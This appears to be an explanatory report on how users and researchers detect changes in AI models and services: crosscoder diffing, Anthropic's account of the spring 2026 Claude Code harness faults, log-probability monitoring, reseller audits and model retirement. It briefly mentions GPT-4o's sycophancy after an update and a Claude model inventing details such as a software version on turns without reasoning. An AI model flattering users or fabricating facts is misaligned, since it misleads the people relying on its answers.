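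Kempf and colleagues tried a related idea on the two Gemini releases, using only the 20 most probable tokens at each position. They looked for places where both models were confident but disagreed. Most of the differences they found were in formatting. In one response, the preview release always continued with a heading, while the stable release always used bold text.

### Comparing models from the inside

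A *crosscoder* extends the sparse autoencoder to two models at once. It learns one list of features for both, with a separate pattern of activity in each model for every feature. If $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$ are the patterns for feature $i$, researchers can measure how much the feature belongs to model A by comparing the patterns' sizes:

$$R_i^A=\frac{\lVert d_i^A\rVert}{\lVert d_i^A\rVert+\lVert d_i^B\rVert}.$$

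A value near 0.5 means the models share the feature, and a value near 1 means it exists almost only in A. Crosscoders tend to miss features found almost only in A, because training favours shared features, which help reconstruct both models' activations.

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) changed the design to correct this. Their version reserves some features for model A, some for model B and the rest for both, and A's features play no part in reconstructing B. Because each model has its own patterns, the two don't need the same architecture. On artificial data with known answers, their version found more of the features unique to one model but also produced more false positives.

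They compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model. To check what a feature did, they used *steering*, strengthening or suppressing it while the model writes. Strengthening one Qwen feature produced Chinese government propaganda, and suppressing it made the model willing to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. A Llama feature produced claims of American superiority. A feature in GPT-OSS-20B controlled refusals on copyright grounds, and strengthening it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

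The copyright feature is the best evidence that the method can find something unexpected, because Jiralerspong and Bricken did not know about the copyright mechanism beforehand. Earlier research had led them to expect political differences, although Anthropic describes the Chinese propaganda feature as the kind of "unknown unknown" that diffing should catch.

Most of the features that the method assigned to one model did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, so someone has to sort through thousands of candidates. The results also vary between training runs. The propaganda feature appeared in all five runs and the American one in four, but some narrower features appeared in only two or three. Ordinary sparse autoencoders have the same weakness. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that often fewer than half of their features stay the same when researchers retrain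 them from a different random starting point. A feature that appears only after an update may therefore reflect the diffing tool's training rather than a change in the model.

Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that model diffing could have flagged GPT-4o's sycophancy before release. Nobody has tested this, and their own method may be poorly suited to comparing GPT-4o before and after the update. The April update was a further round of training on an existing model, and they report that their method can perform poorly when one model is a fine-tuned version of the other. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) also finds existing crosscoders too insensitive to the subtle changes that fine-tuning makes, and proposes a variant to detect them. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, had more success by subtracting one model's activations from the other's and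 training a sparse autoencoder on the difference.

Detecting the change was also only part of the problem in April 2025. OpenAI's expert testers had noticed that the new GPT-4o's tone was different, and the company released the model anyway. A diffing tool might have shown that it was warmer and agreed with users more often. Measurements and examples would have been harder to dismiss than a feeling, but someone would still have had to decide that the change was a fault.

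### Who can use each method

| Method | What the tester needs | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|
| Language model compares responses | Both versions' responses to the same prompts | Any customer who has saved the old responses or can still use the old version |
| Sparse autoencoder in a separate reader model | The same responses, and hardware to run a large open-weight model | Customers with technical staff |
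| Comparing the most probable tokens | Probabilities from both versions for the same text | Customers whose provider supplies them |
| Diff Mining | Logits from both versions, which must divide text into the same tokens | Usually the provider, or anyone with open-weight models |
| Crosscoders | Activations from inside both models | The provider, or anyone with open-weight models |
| Simulated deployment | Recent real conversations and the unreleased model | The provider |

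Once outsiders have access to a model, they can imitate the last method using public conversations. When OpenAI replaced its own recent data with 100,000 WildChat conversations, the average error of its forecasts rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. Forecasts with the larger error are still accurate enough to detect a large change in a common fault.

The clerk at the furniture shop can use only the first method without help, but it suits her fairly well. She can save the old version's responses to 1,000 of her own customers' messages, which are more likely than WildChat prompts to reveal changes that matter to the shop. She should run the old version on them twice to allow for non-determinism. If ambiguous day-first dates appear in 4% of messages, about 40 of the 1,000 will contain one, which is enough for a change in how the model reads them to form a separate group. A change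 that affects one message in 5,000 will probably not appear at all. She has to save the responses before the update, so she needs to know that one is coming.

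## Claude Code in spring 2026: changed behaviour from unchanged models

An AI product's behaviour can change while its model stays the same, and comparing model versions can't explain such a change. In March and April 2026, many users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained that the Claude models in it had become careless and forgetful. On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed the decline to three changes in the tool's *harness*, the software around a model that supplies its instructions, memory, tools and settings. The changes also affected two related products, but not the programming interface (API) through which developers send requests directly to the same models.

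A coding harness sends the model the instructions, the task and the session history. The model answers with text or a request to use a tool, such as one that opens a file. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the history and sends everything again. The model has no memory between requests, so changing what the harness sends can change the model's work without any new training. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, tested a harness that shortened old tool results as the history filled up and intervened when work stalled. Unchanged models completed more programming tasks with it when space for the history was limited.

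### What each change did

| Change | Active in 2026 | Models | Who met it | Likely symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Users who had not chosen an effort level | Faster but less thorough work |
| Fault that discarded earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Users who resumed a session after more than an hour | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool, usage limits running out sooner |
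| Instruction limiting length | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Users whose copy had the new system prompt | Slightly worse code |

The effort setting controls how much the model reasons before it acts. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen appeared frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but was much faster on most tasks. The company made medium the default and announced the change in a dialog box, and most users kept the new setting.

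The second change concerned prompt caching, in which Anthropic's servers keep a processed copy of recent text to avoid processing it again for the next request. They delete the copy after a period of inactivity, so when a user returns later, they have to process the whole history again. In a session of 900,000 tokens, this can use up a significant part of the user's allowance, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Anthropic meant to reduce this usage by deleting the model's old reasoning once, when the user came back. Because of a bug, the harness kept deleting all but the latest piece of reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session.

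For example, a developer might return from lunch and ask for a repair, and the model might reason that it must not rename a database column because another program reads it. A few turns later, the history would still contain the edits but not the reason for them, so the model might rename the column, or reopen the same files to work out what it was doing. Because of the repeated deletions, the stored copy also no longer matched the history, and Anthropic believes the resulting extra processing explains why some users' limits ran out early.

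Anthropic added the length instruction because Opus 4.7 wrote much more than its predecessor. It limited text between tool calls to 25 words, and final responses to 100 unless the task needed more. Anthropic had already observed that the extra writing made Opus 4.7 better at hard problems, so the limits may have removed useful reasoning along with the padding.

### Why users' reports conflicted

On 28 March, a developer who had never chosen an effort level might have noticed hastier work from Claude Code. One who had chosen high effort but left sessions open overnight would have noticed forgetfulness. A third who used high effort and only short sessions would have noticed no change, and could reasonably have doubted the other two's reports.

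On 26 March, the day the caching fault appeared, Anthropic also tightened usage limits at peak hours (VentureBeat, 2026), so a user whose allowance ran out early couldn't tell which of the two was responsible. It is also unclear when the medium default ended. Anthropic says it reversed the change on 7 April, but the release note that VentureBeat describes mentions business customers and people who pay per request, not individual subscribers, so some subscribers may have stayed on medium effort for longer.

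According to Anthropic's dates, none of the three changes was active from 11 to 15 April, yet some of the most widely shared complaints appeared then. Anyone who moved to Opus 4.7 on 16 April got a new instruction along with the new model.

### Why tests and staff missed the faults

Anthropic's tests did detect the effect of lower effort. The company misjudged how much users would mind it.

The caching fault got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and staff who used the tool in their own work. It occurred only in sessions left idle, which Anthropic called a corner case. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, disagreed, at least for his own use. He had 11 such sessions open and estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones. A test that starts a fresh session for each task would never trigger the fault,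 however many tasks it included.

Two unrelated experiments also hid the fault. One, which ran only inside Anthropic, concerned how its servers queued messages. The other changed how the tool displayed the model's reasoning, which suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions. Engineers therefore missed it even when they tested the public version, and took more than a week to find the cause. When they later gave the faulty code to Anthropic's automated reviewer, Opus 4.7 found the fault if it had access to all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

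The length instruction passed several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The same drop in two models is less likely to be chance than a single bad result among many tests.

A drop of this size is hard to see. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three coding harnesses and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. On 45 hard tasks, switching harness changed the outcome of about 13% of tasks, and so did simply running the same harness again. They estimate that a comparison on 445 tasks detects a difference of about five points four times in five. The number of tasks needed grows with the inverse square of the difference, so detecting three points equally reliably would take about

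$$445\times\left(\frac{5}{3}\right)^2\approx 1{,}240\text{ tasks}.$$

Liu and Han also found larger effects in particular combinations of harness and model. With one Qwen model, the harness OpenCode scored eight to nine points lower than the other two, apparently because it did not continue responses that had reached the length limit. With a DeepSeek model, it scored 14 points higher than one of the other two. A harness change that is harmless with one model can therefore worsen performance with another.

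### How users came to suspect the model

Users saw worse results under the same model name, and many concluded that Anthropic had secretly weakened the model. One widely shared post said that Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% on BridgeBench, a test of whether a model avoids making up answers. Paul Calcraft, an outside researcher, objected that the first result covered six tasks and the second 30, VentureBeat reported. On the tasks common to both, the score had fallen only from 87.6% to 85.4%.

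Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, filed the most detailed complaint on GitHub on 2 April, based on an analysis of 6,852 session logs. Between early February and late March, the number of files the model read for each edit fell from 6.6 to 2.0, and the share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) gives the same figures. The complaint attributed the loss of quality to reduced reasoning and linked it to an update in early March that had hidden the reasoning from users.

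The logs are good evidence that something changed, but weaker evidence about the cause. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied on the forum Hacker News as bcherny that the update affected only the display, so the reasoning still took place but was no longer included in the logs on users' computers. He suggested that the cause was instead the lower effort default and a February change that let Opus 4.6 set its own reasoning length. He did not mention the caching fault, which was active at the time.

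The three changes in Anthropic's later account also cannot explain most of the fall in reading. The model was already down to 2.8 reads per edit in the week of 16 February, before any of them. The release of Opus 4.6 that month, the new way of allocating reasoning, or different work could each have contributed. In March the user also began running ten or more simultaneous sessions across ten projects, up from between one and three sessions. The analysis also reports that a script that caught phrases such as "good stopping point" fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. This count is less informative than it looks, because the user had chosen the phrases in response to incidents from the bad period.

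Some users also changed their own instructions. In *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates*, StanAngeloff described adding more and more rules to the file that the tool reads at the start of a session. These rules may have helped at the time, but they made later sessions harder to compare with earlier ones.

### Observations that separate the explanations

| Explanation | What a user could expect to see |
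|---|---|
| New weights | The same prompts and settings also give different results through the API |
| Lower effort | Choosing high effort restores the old behaviour |
| Discarded reasoning | Resumed sessions go wrong, but new sessions given the same task do not |
| New instruction | Several models change at once, starting with one release of the tool |
| Fault in the servers | Some API requests go wrong while identical ones succeed, or one cloud platform differs from another |
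| Different work | Old tasks, rerun from the same starting code, succeed as often as before |

The API test is the most useful here because none of the three changes reached the API. To run it, a user needs results saved from before the decline and a simple harness that stays the same. Liu and Han's study included such a harness, which gives the model only the command line as a tool. If the API results have not changed, new weights are an unlikely explanation.

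Matching a symptom to a release is possible but laborious. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists dated changes for each version, and a command shows the installed version. But the version number rose from 2.1.101 to 2.1.116 between 10 and 20 April. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) found that coding harnesses average 10 to 18 releases a week, and that most update automatically or press users to upgrade. Reinstalling an old version is also an imperfect test because Anthropic can switch experiments on and off remotely. According to VentureBeat, Cherny said that users who turned off usage reporting also disabled those switches, which could change how long their text stayed in the cache.

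Anthropic has evidence that users lack. In another reply, bcherny examined five of one user's sessions. Every request had specified high effort, which ruled out the new default as the cause. The model had invented details, such as a software version, on turns where it had done no reasoning, while turns with deep reasoning were correct. bcherny suggested turning off the feature that lets the model decide how long to reason. The user still got poor results after doing so, which suggests that too little reasoning was at most part of the explanation.

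The named model may not handle every task in a session. InfoQ reported complaints that Claude Code passed some tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, and that users could see this only in detailed logs.

### What Anthropic changed afterwards

Anthropic had found the harmful instruction by *ablation*, which means removing one part of a system and rerunning the tests with everything else the same. If $S(P)$ is the score with the full system prompt $P$, the effect of line $i$ is

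$$\Delta_i=S(P)-S(P\text{ without line }i).$$

A negative value means the line does harm. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that such a result holds only for the configuration tested. If two lines both ask for brevity, removing either may change nothing because the other still has its effect. This caveat applies here because Anthropic says the length instruction did harm in combination with other prompt changes.

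The company plans to continue these ablations and to run a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt. It will also restrict instructions written for one model to that model. That restriction would have spared users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 an instruction intended for Opus 4.7.

More staff will use exactly the same version as the public. This should reveal faults that internal experiments hide, but it might not have exposed the caching fault, which engineers also missed in the public version.

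For changes that might make the model less capable, Anthropic will add waiting periods to watch for problems and release the change gradually. Gradual release lets the company compare users with and without the change on the same day, so other events affect both groups. This comparison can still miss a problem that affects only some sessions, unless the company examines those sessions separately. Suppose 10,000 sessions have a change and 10,000 don't, 1% of sessions normally lead to a complaint, and the change doubles this rate in the fifth of sessions that users resume after a break. Total complaints would rise from about 100 to 120, which could easily be chance ($p\approx 0.18$). Complaints in resumed sessions would rise from 20 to 40, which is much stronger evidence of a problem ($p\approx 0.01$).

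Anthropic also opened an account on X to explain product decisions. Many users had lost patience by then. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reported that some felt "gaslit" because the company had at first implied that nothing was wrong. Better explanations would help with deliberate changes, but Anthropic could not have announced a bug it did not know about.

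### The faults of August 2025

Anthropic had published a similar account in September 2025, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which describes three overlapping faults in the hardware and software that run its models. As in 2026, the model weights had not changed.

The first fault sent some requests for Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, but 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Even at a constant 0.8%, someone who sends 45 requests would have about a 30% chance of at least one error if each request were routed independently. But follow-up requests tended to go to the same server, so some users got a long run of poor responses while others got none.

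The second fault occasionally inserted tokens that didn't belong, such as Thai characters in an English answer. The third sometimes removed the most probable next token from consideration, depending on unrelated factors such as whether debugging tools were switched on. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this fault until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem.

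As in 2026, Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Unlike the 2026 faults, these affected the API, so a user who relied on the API test could have wrongly blamed new weights. Comparing cloud platforms would have been more informative, because the second and third faults did not occur on Amazon's or Google's platforms, and the first was rare there.

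Anthropic responded by promising more sensitive tests that would run continuously on the systems its customers use. These tests may be why it could immediately confirm in 2026 that its API and servers were working normally. But server tests don't cover what a harness deletes from a session while the user is away.

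## Detecting unannounced changes: 189 model services checked every hour

A Claude Code user who suspected a change in the model could have sent the same requests through the API every day and compared the answers. Few people keep this up, because it costs money and the answers vary even when the model hasn't changed. DailyBench, which ran benchmark questions on five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found a way to monitor a model for about 14 cents a year. They used it to check 189 services every hour, each service being one model offered by one provider.

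An unchanged service can answer the same prompt in different ways, so the tester has to decide whether it still draws its answers from the same *distribution*, meaning that each possible answer is as likely as before. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, set this out as a statistical problem. Let $P(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the service used to give answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $Q(y\mid x)$ the probability that it does so now. The tester collects answers from both periods and tests the hypothesis that

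$$P(y\mid x)=Q(y\mid x)\quad\text{for every answer } y \text{ and every prompt } x \text{ in the test.}$$

Testers can compare a service's answers with those from a trusted copy of the model instead of with its old answers. Gao and colleagues line up pairs of answers and count the positions where they match. If answers from different sources match less often than answers from the same source, the distributions probably differ. With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, their test typically had a 77% chance of detecting changes such as storing the weights with less precision.

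In the summer of 2024, researchers tested 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's open-weight Llama models. Eleven of the services gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar, but running one every hour would be expensive.

### Log probabilities and why they vary

A language model converts its logits into a probability for each possible next token. A *log probability* is the natural logarithm of one of these probabilities, so a token with a 50% chance has a log probability of −0.69 and one with a 5% chance has −3.00. Some providers return the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens along with the answer.

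A tester can learn much more from these numbers than from the answer. If a model begins its reply with "Hello" 61% of the time, a tester who sees only the text needs hundreds of calls to estimate that figure, while the log probability gives it in one call, apart from small fluctuations. When Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks, each token's log probability fluctuated around its average.

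The fluctuations come mainly from the same rounding errors that disturbed the leakage experiments. These errors depend on how many requests a server processes together. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that the size of this batch affects the order in which the server adds numbers, and with rounding, the order can change the total. If every result is rounded to three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. The numbers a customer gets therefore depend on how busy the server is.

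Thinking Machines asked an unchanged Qwen3 model to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at a temperature of zero, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Changing the number or version of the graphics chips can also alter a model's responses, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

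### One letter in, one token out

A tester therefore can't just check whether the log probabilities are the same as yesterday's. Chauvin and colleagues compare averages instead:

1. Send the prompt "x", request a single token, and record the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. Repeat this $N$ times in each of two periods.
2. If a token is missing from one response's list, give it the lowest value in that list, since its true value can't be higher.
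3. Calculate each token's average log probability in each period, $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$.
4. Take the average size of the differences across all $n$ tokens:

$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|.$$

5. Pool the responses, split them at random into two groups of $N$, and recalculate $S$. Repeat this many times. The share of random splits with an $S$ at least as large as the real one is the $p$-value.

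Suppose a tester makes four calls before a possible change and four after it, and the service returns two tokens.

| Token | Before | Average | After | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello" | −0.50, −0.52, −0.48, −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.60, −0.62, −0.58, −0.60 | −0.60 |
| "The" | −1.20, −1.16, −1.24, −1.20 | −1.20 | −1.00, −1.04, −0.96, −1.00 | −1.00 |

The averages differ by 0.10 and 0.20, so $S=0.15$. A split that puts the first two calls from each period in one group and the rest in the other gives only 0.01. Eight calls can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, and only the real division and the same division with the groups swapped give a value as high as 0.15. The $p$-value is therefore 2/70, or about 0.03.

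The probability of "Hello" has fallen from 61% to 55%, and the probability of "The" has risen from 30% to 37%. A tester who saw only the chosen tokens would need roughly 800 calls in each period for an 80% chance of detecting the rise in "The".

A single-letter prompt is enough to detect a change because most changes to a model affect its calculations for every input, as the leakage experiments showed for narrow training. When Chauvin and colleagues compared 16 prompts, the longest did only about one percentage point better than "x".

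### Tests on deliberately altered models

To find out how small a change the method could detect, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 variants of each of five open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned some variants on 1 to 512 conversations, removed weights from others, and added random noise to the rest. They also mixed their requests with simulated traffic to reproduce the fluctuations of a busy server.

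They compared their method with Gao and colleagues' test and with a set of algebra questions, where a shift in the share of correct answers signals a change. The score below is the chance that a method gives a higher value when comparing the original model with an altered one than when comparing the original with itself. Guessing would score 50%.

| Method | Prompts | Score | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
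| Log probability tracking | The letter "x" | 91.5% | $0.14 |
| Algebra test | 100 multiple-choice questions | 87.8% | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 25 passages to continue | 67.0% | $146 |

The costs assume that each prompt is sent once an hour at GPT-4.1's prices. Each test in the comparison used ten responses per prompt from each period, so a tester sending prompts at this rate would need ten hours after a change to collect a full new set.

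The margins of error for the first two scores overlap, so the evidence that the methods differ in cost is much stronger than the evidence that they differ in overall accuracy. Log probability tracking was still clearly better at detecting some small changes. It reliably detected the removal of one weight in 1,024, whereas the algebra test needed about one in 16 to be removed and model equality testing needed half. All three methods had trouble detecting light LoRA fine-tuning, which changes the weights much less than ordinary fine-tuning does.

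### What the hourly checks found

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 services from ten providers for more than four months in 2025. They compared each run of 24 hourly responses with the next 24. With so many comparisons, an ordinary 5% cut-off would have raised about 227 false alarms a day, so they counted a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that service.

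This rule is strict, since a value of 1.0 means the tokens' probabilities typically rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7. The shift in the example above would not have counted.

They found 37 suspected changes on 29 services. Two of the 37 were on free versions of services whose paid versions changed as well.

| Provider | Services | Combined monitoring time (years) | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
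| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1.1 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The overall rate was 0.86 changes per service per year. At that rate, OpenAI's services would have had about six changes in the time monitored, and the chance of none would be roughly one in 400 if changes happened independently. OpenAI's services therefore seem to have had fewer large changes than average. The zeros for Hyperbolic and DeepSeek mean little because their services were monitored so briefly. One of Azure's two changes was on GPT-4o, while OpenAI's own pinned version of GPT-4o showed none, so a model with the same name can be stable with one provider and not with another.

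Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, partly because about 150 of the 189 services came from companies that mostly host such models. Publishing a model's weights therefore doesn't guarantee that a hosted version will stay the same. Anyone can download the original file and check it, but a hosting company's customers can't see whether the company uses that file, how it rounds the weights, or what software it runs them on.

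In June and July 2025, Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers about changes the team had already noticed. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. No provider confirmed any specific change, so nobody knows how many of the 37 were false alarms or how many smaller changes the rule missed. At least one of the 37 was probably trivial. On a Chutes service, the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change in how the service converts tokens to text.

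*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes another monitoring system, which collects 800 very short responses to a fixed set of prompts every few hours, converts them into lists of numbers and compares them with an earlier set. In December 2025 the system flagged a change at the hosting company Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. The model's name stayed the same, and Parasail did not mention any change to the weights in its reply.

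Leshin and colleagues also compared companies that hosted the same version of Moonshot's Kimi K2. In November 2025, Moonshot's own service showed no changes, while nearly every new set of responses from DeepInfra differed enough from the last baseline to count as a change. A user who tested a hypothesis on DeepInfra's service one day would have had little assurance that it still held the next, even with no specific update to explain a change.

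### Detecting changes from text alone

Most services don't return log probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, get around this with *border inputs*, prompts for which two first tokens are almost exactly tied. Suppose the logits of the two leading tokens differ by $\Delta$ and all other tokens are far behind. At temperature $T$, the model picks the first token with probability

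$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/T}}.$$

If the tokens are tied, $\Delta=0$ and $p$ is 50% at any temperature. If an update then raises $\Delta$ to 0.01, $p$ rises to 50.2% at a temperature of 1, which is too small a change to notice, but to 99.995% at a temperature of 0.001. If $\Delta$ had started at 5, the model would have picked the first token practically every time at the low temperature, before and after the update. So at low temperature, prompts that produce near-ties are extremely sensitive to small changes in the model, and other prompts are almost useless for detecting them.

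Border inputs are easy to find. The tester sends very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps the ones that produce more than one answer. Even at zero, rounding errors can tip an almost exact tie either way. If a prompt is evenly balanced between two answers, three calls will produce both 75% of the time. For up to five of the prompts kept, the tester records 50 answers as a reference and then repeats each prompt three times at every check.

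If a model gives the same answer three times in a row to each of five balanced prompts, the two possible answers are probably no longer equally likely. For an unchanged model, the chance of this is one in four for each prompt, so it would happen on all five in only about one in 1,000 checks.

On a nine-model version of the benchmark, this method scored 90% for $2.20 a year. The best of the other text-only methods scored 61% for the same money, and 88% for $67. Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs on 76% of 131 commercial services after trying up to 2,000 prompts on each, without paying for additional reasoning. A border input for one model usually doesn't work for another, so the tester may have to search again after a change.

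They monitored 53 services once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One was on Hyperbolic, which had shown none in the first study. That is about 2.4 changes per service per year, nearly three times the rate in the first study. But the method, the alarm rule and the services were different, so this doesn't show that changes had become more frequent.

One of the eight matched a public record. On 29 January 2026, the hosting company Together AI began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral 3 14B, a different model with twice as many parameters. It announced this in its changelog, but customers who didn't read it would have kept using the old name. *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* argues that small changes are acceptable if providers disclose them, so that customers can check whether their own uses are affected.

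### Checking a reseller

Some customers buy access to models through a reseller, which passes their requests to the original provider, or claims to. A dishonest reseller can save money by using a cheaper model. GPT-6 Sol, for example, costs 20 times as much per token as GPT-6 Luna. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied model equality testing to three unofficial resellers. On mathematics and science questions, the answers that one reseller sold as coming from GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini were statistically distinguishable from those of the official models.

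*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a cheaper test for this purpose. It relies on language models being bad at choosing at random. When asked to pick a number, letter or colour from a list, each model picks certain options more often than others. The tester asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the answers with 1,000 stored answers per question from a source known to use the real model.

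A standard chi-squared test gives a $p$-value for each question. Miao and colleagues then combine the five with a formula that gives the most weight to the smallest:

$$T=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\tan\!\left[\pi\left(\tfrac12-p_j\right)\right],\qquad p=\frac12-\frac{\arctan T}{\pi}.$$

If four questions show nothing unusual ($p_j=0.5$) and the fifth gives 0.001, the combined $p$-value is about 0.005. One question is therefore enough to reveal a change, which is useful because two models may happen to share most of their favourites.

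Miao and colleagues tried substituting each of 16 current models for every other. For the four models they studied in most detail, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time. An audit of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048, plus a one-time cost of up to $0.96 to collect the reference answers.

The test is much less useful for explaining why two services differ. Miao and colleagues kept the right model but changed its instructions or settings. After small changes, such as adding a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of the time. DeepSeek Flash almost never passed after instructions about style, such as answering in lower case. An honest reseller that adds a line to every request could therefore fail. It would be unfair to treat that failure as evidence of fraud, but it is a correct warning for a customer whose hypotheses rest on the model's behaviour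 without the added line.

A reseller could also recognise the five questions and send only those to the real model, so a pass is weaker evidence than a failure.

### What an alarm leaves open

Log probability tracking is the cheapest of these methods, but only 164 (23%) of the 710 services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. Providers can also make the method more expensive. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when customers used them through OpenRouter, though not through its own API. The text-only method relies on the first token the model writes, which testers can't see on Amazon's service for OpenAI's open-weight models because hidden reasoning comes before the answer.

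Checking once an hour can miss faults that affect few requests, such as Anthropic's routing fault of August 2025. That fault initially affected 0.8% of requests, so a day of 24 hourly calls, each routed independently, would have had an 82% chance of missing it entirely.

An alarm doesn't show whether the cause is a new model or a replaced machine, or whether anyone's results will be worse. Among the Llama services, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate relationship between how far apart two services' answers were and how much their accuracy on programming tasks differed ($R^2=0.39$). In a few cases the answers were far apart but the accuracy was nearly the same, often because both services were almost always wrong, in different ways.

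These methods also test only the service that receives the requests. Claude Code's decline in spring 2026 came from its harness, so a probe sent through the API would not have detected it. The system prompt of the Grok chatbot on the social network X changed three times in 2025. xAI and one of its founders blamed two of the changes on rogue employees and one on a bad update. A tester monitoring xAI's API would probably have missed these changes if they applied only to the version on X.

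The clerk at the furniture shop could still benefit from sending "x" every hour, if her provider returns log probabilities. She would learn when to rerun her stored messages, including after unannounced updates, but not whether the model now reads 05/08 correctly. She would also learn of a change only after it happened, when she might no longer be able to put new questions to the old version.

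## When the old version is switched off: retirement and open-source applications

The clerk can avoid most model changes by pinning a version, which means having her booking form request a dated model name instead of a general one. The provider's next release then doesn't affect the form, and what she learned in April still applies in September. A pinned service can still change without notice, as the hourly checks showed, but the bigger limitation is that the provider eventually retires the version. OpenAI will retire gpt-5-2025-08-07 on 11 December 2026, 16 months after the date in its name. Anthropic retired claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 on 30 November, after 14 months. Users can't run a version after it is retired, so they have only the answers they saved.

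People who use a chat app have less control. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT 15 days later, on 13 February. It had removed the model once before and brought it back after some paying users said they needed more time to move important tasks. Companies that pinned GPT-4o through the API can keep using it until 14 January 2027, 11 months longer.

### What the three providers promise

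The table gives the current policies of OpenAI, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page and Google.

| Provider | Minimum notice | Model names | Requests after retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months for generally available models, three for specialised ones, possibly two weeks for previews | A dated name refers to one version | Fail |
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | Each name refers to one model, with a date up to Opus 4.5 | Fail |
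| Google | Two weeks for previews, no general minimum for stable models | Stable models "usually don't change", and "latest" names switch after two weeks' notice by email | Fail, or go to another model |

OpenAI allows itself shorter notice if safety or compliance requires it. On 14 October 2026, it announced that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions would leave the API on 14 January 2027, giving three months' notice for generally available models. OpenAI doesn't give a reason on its page.

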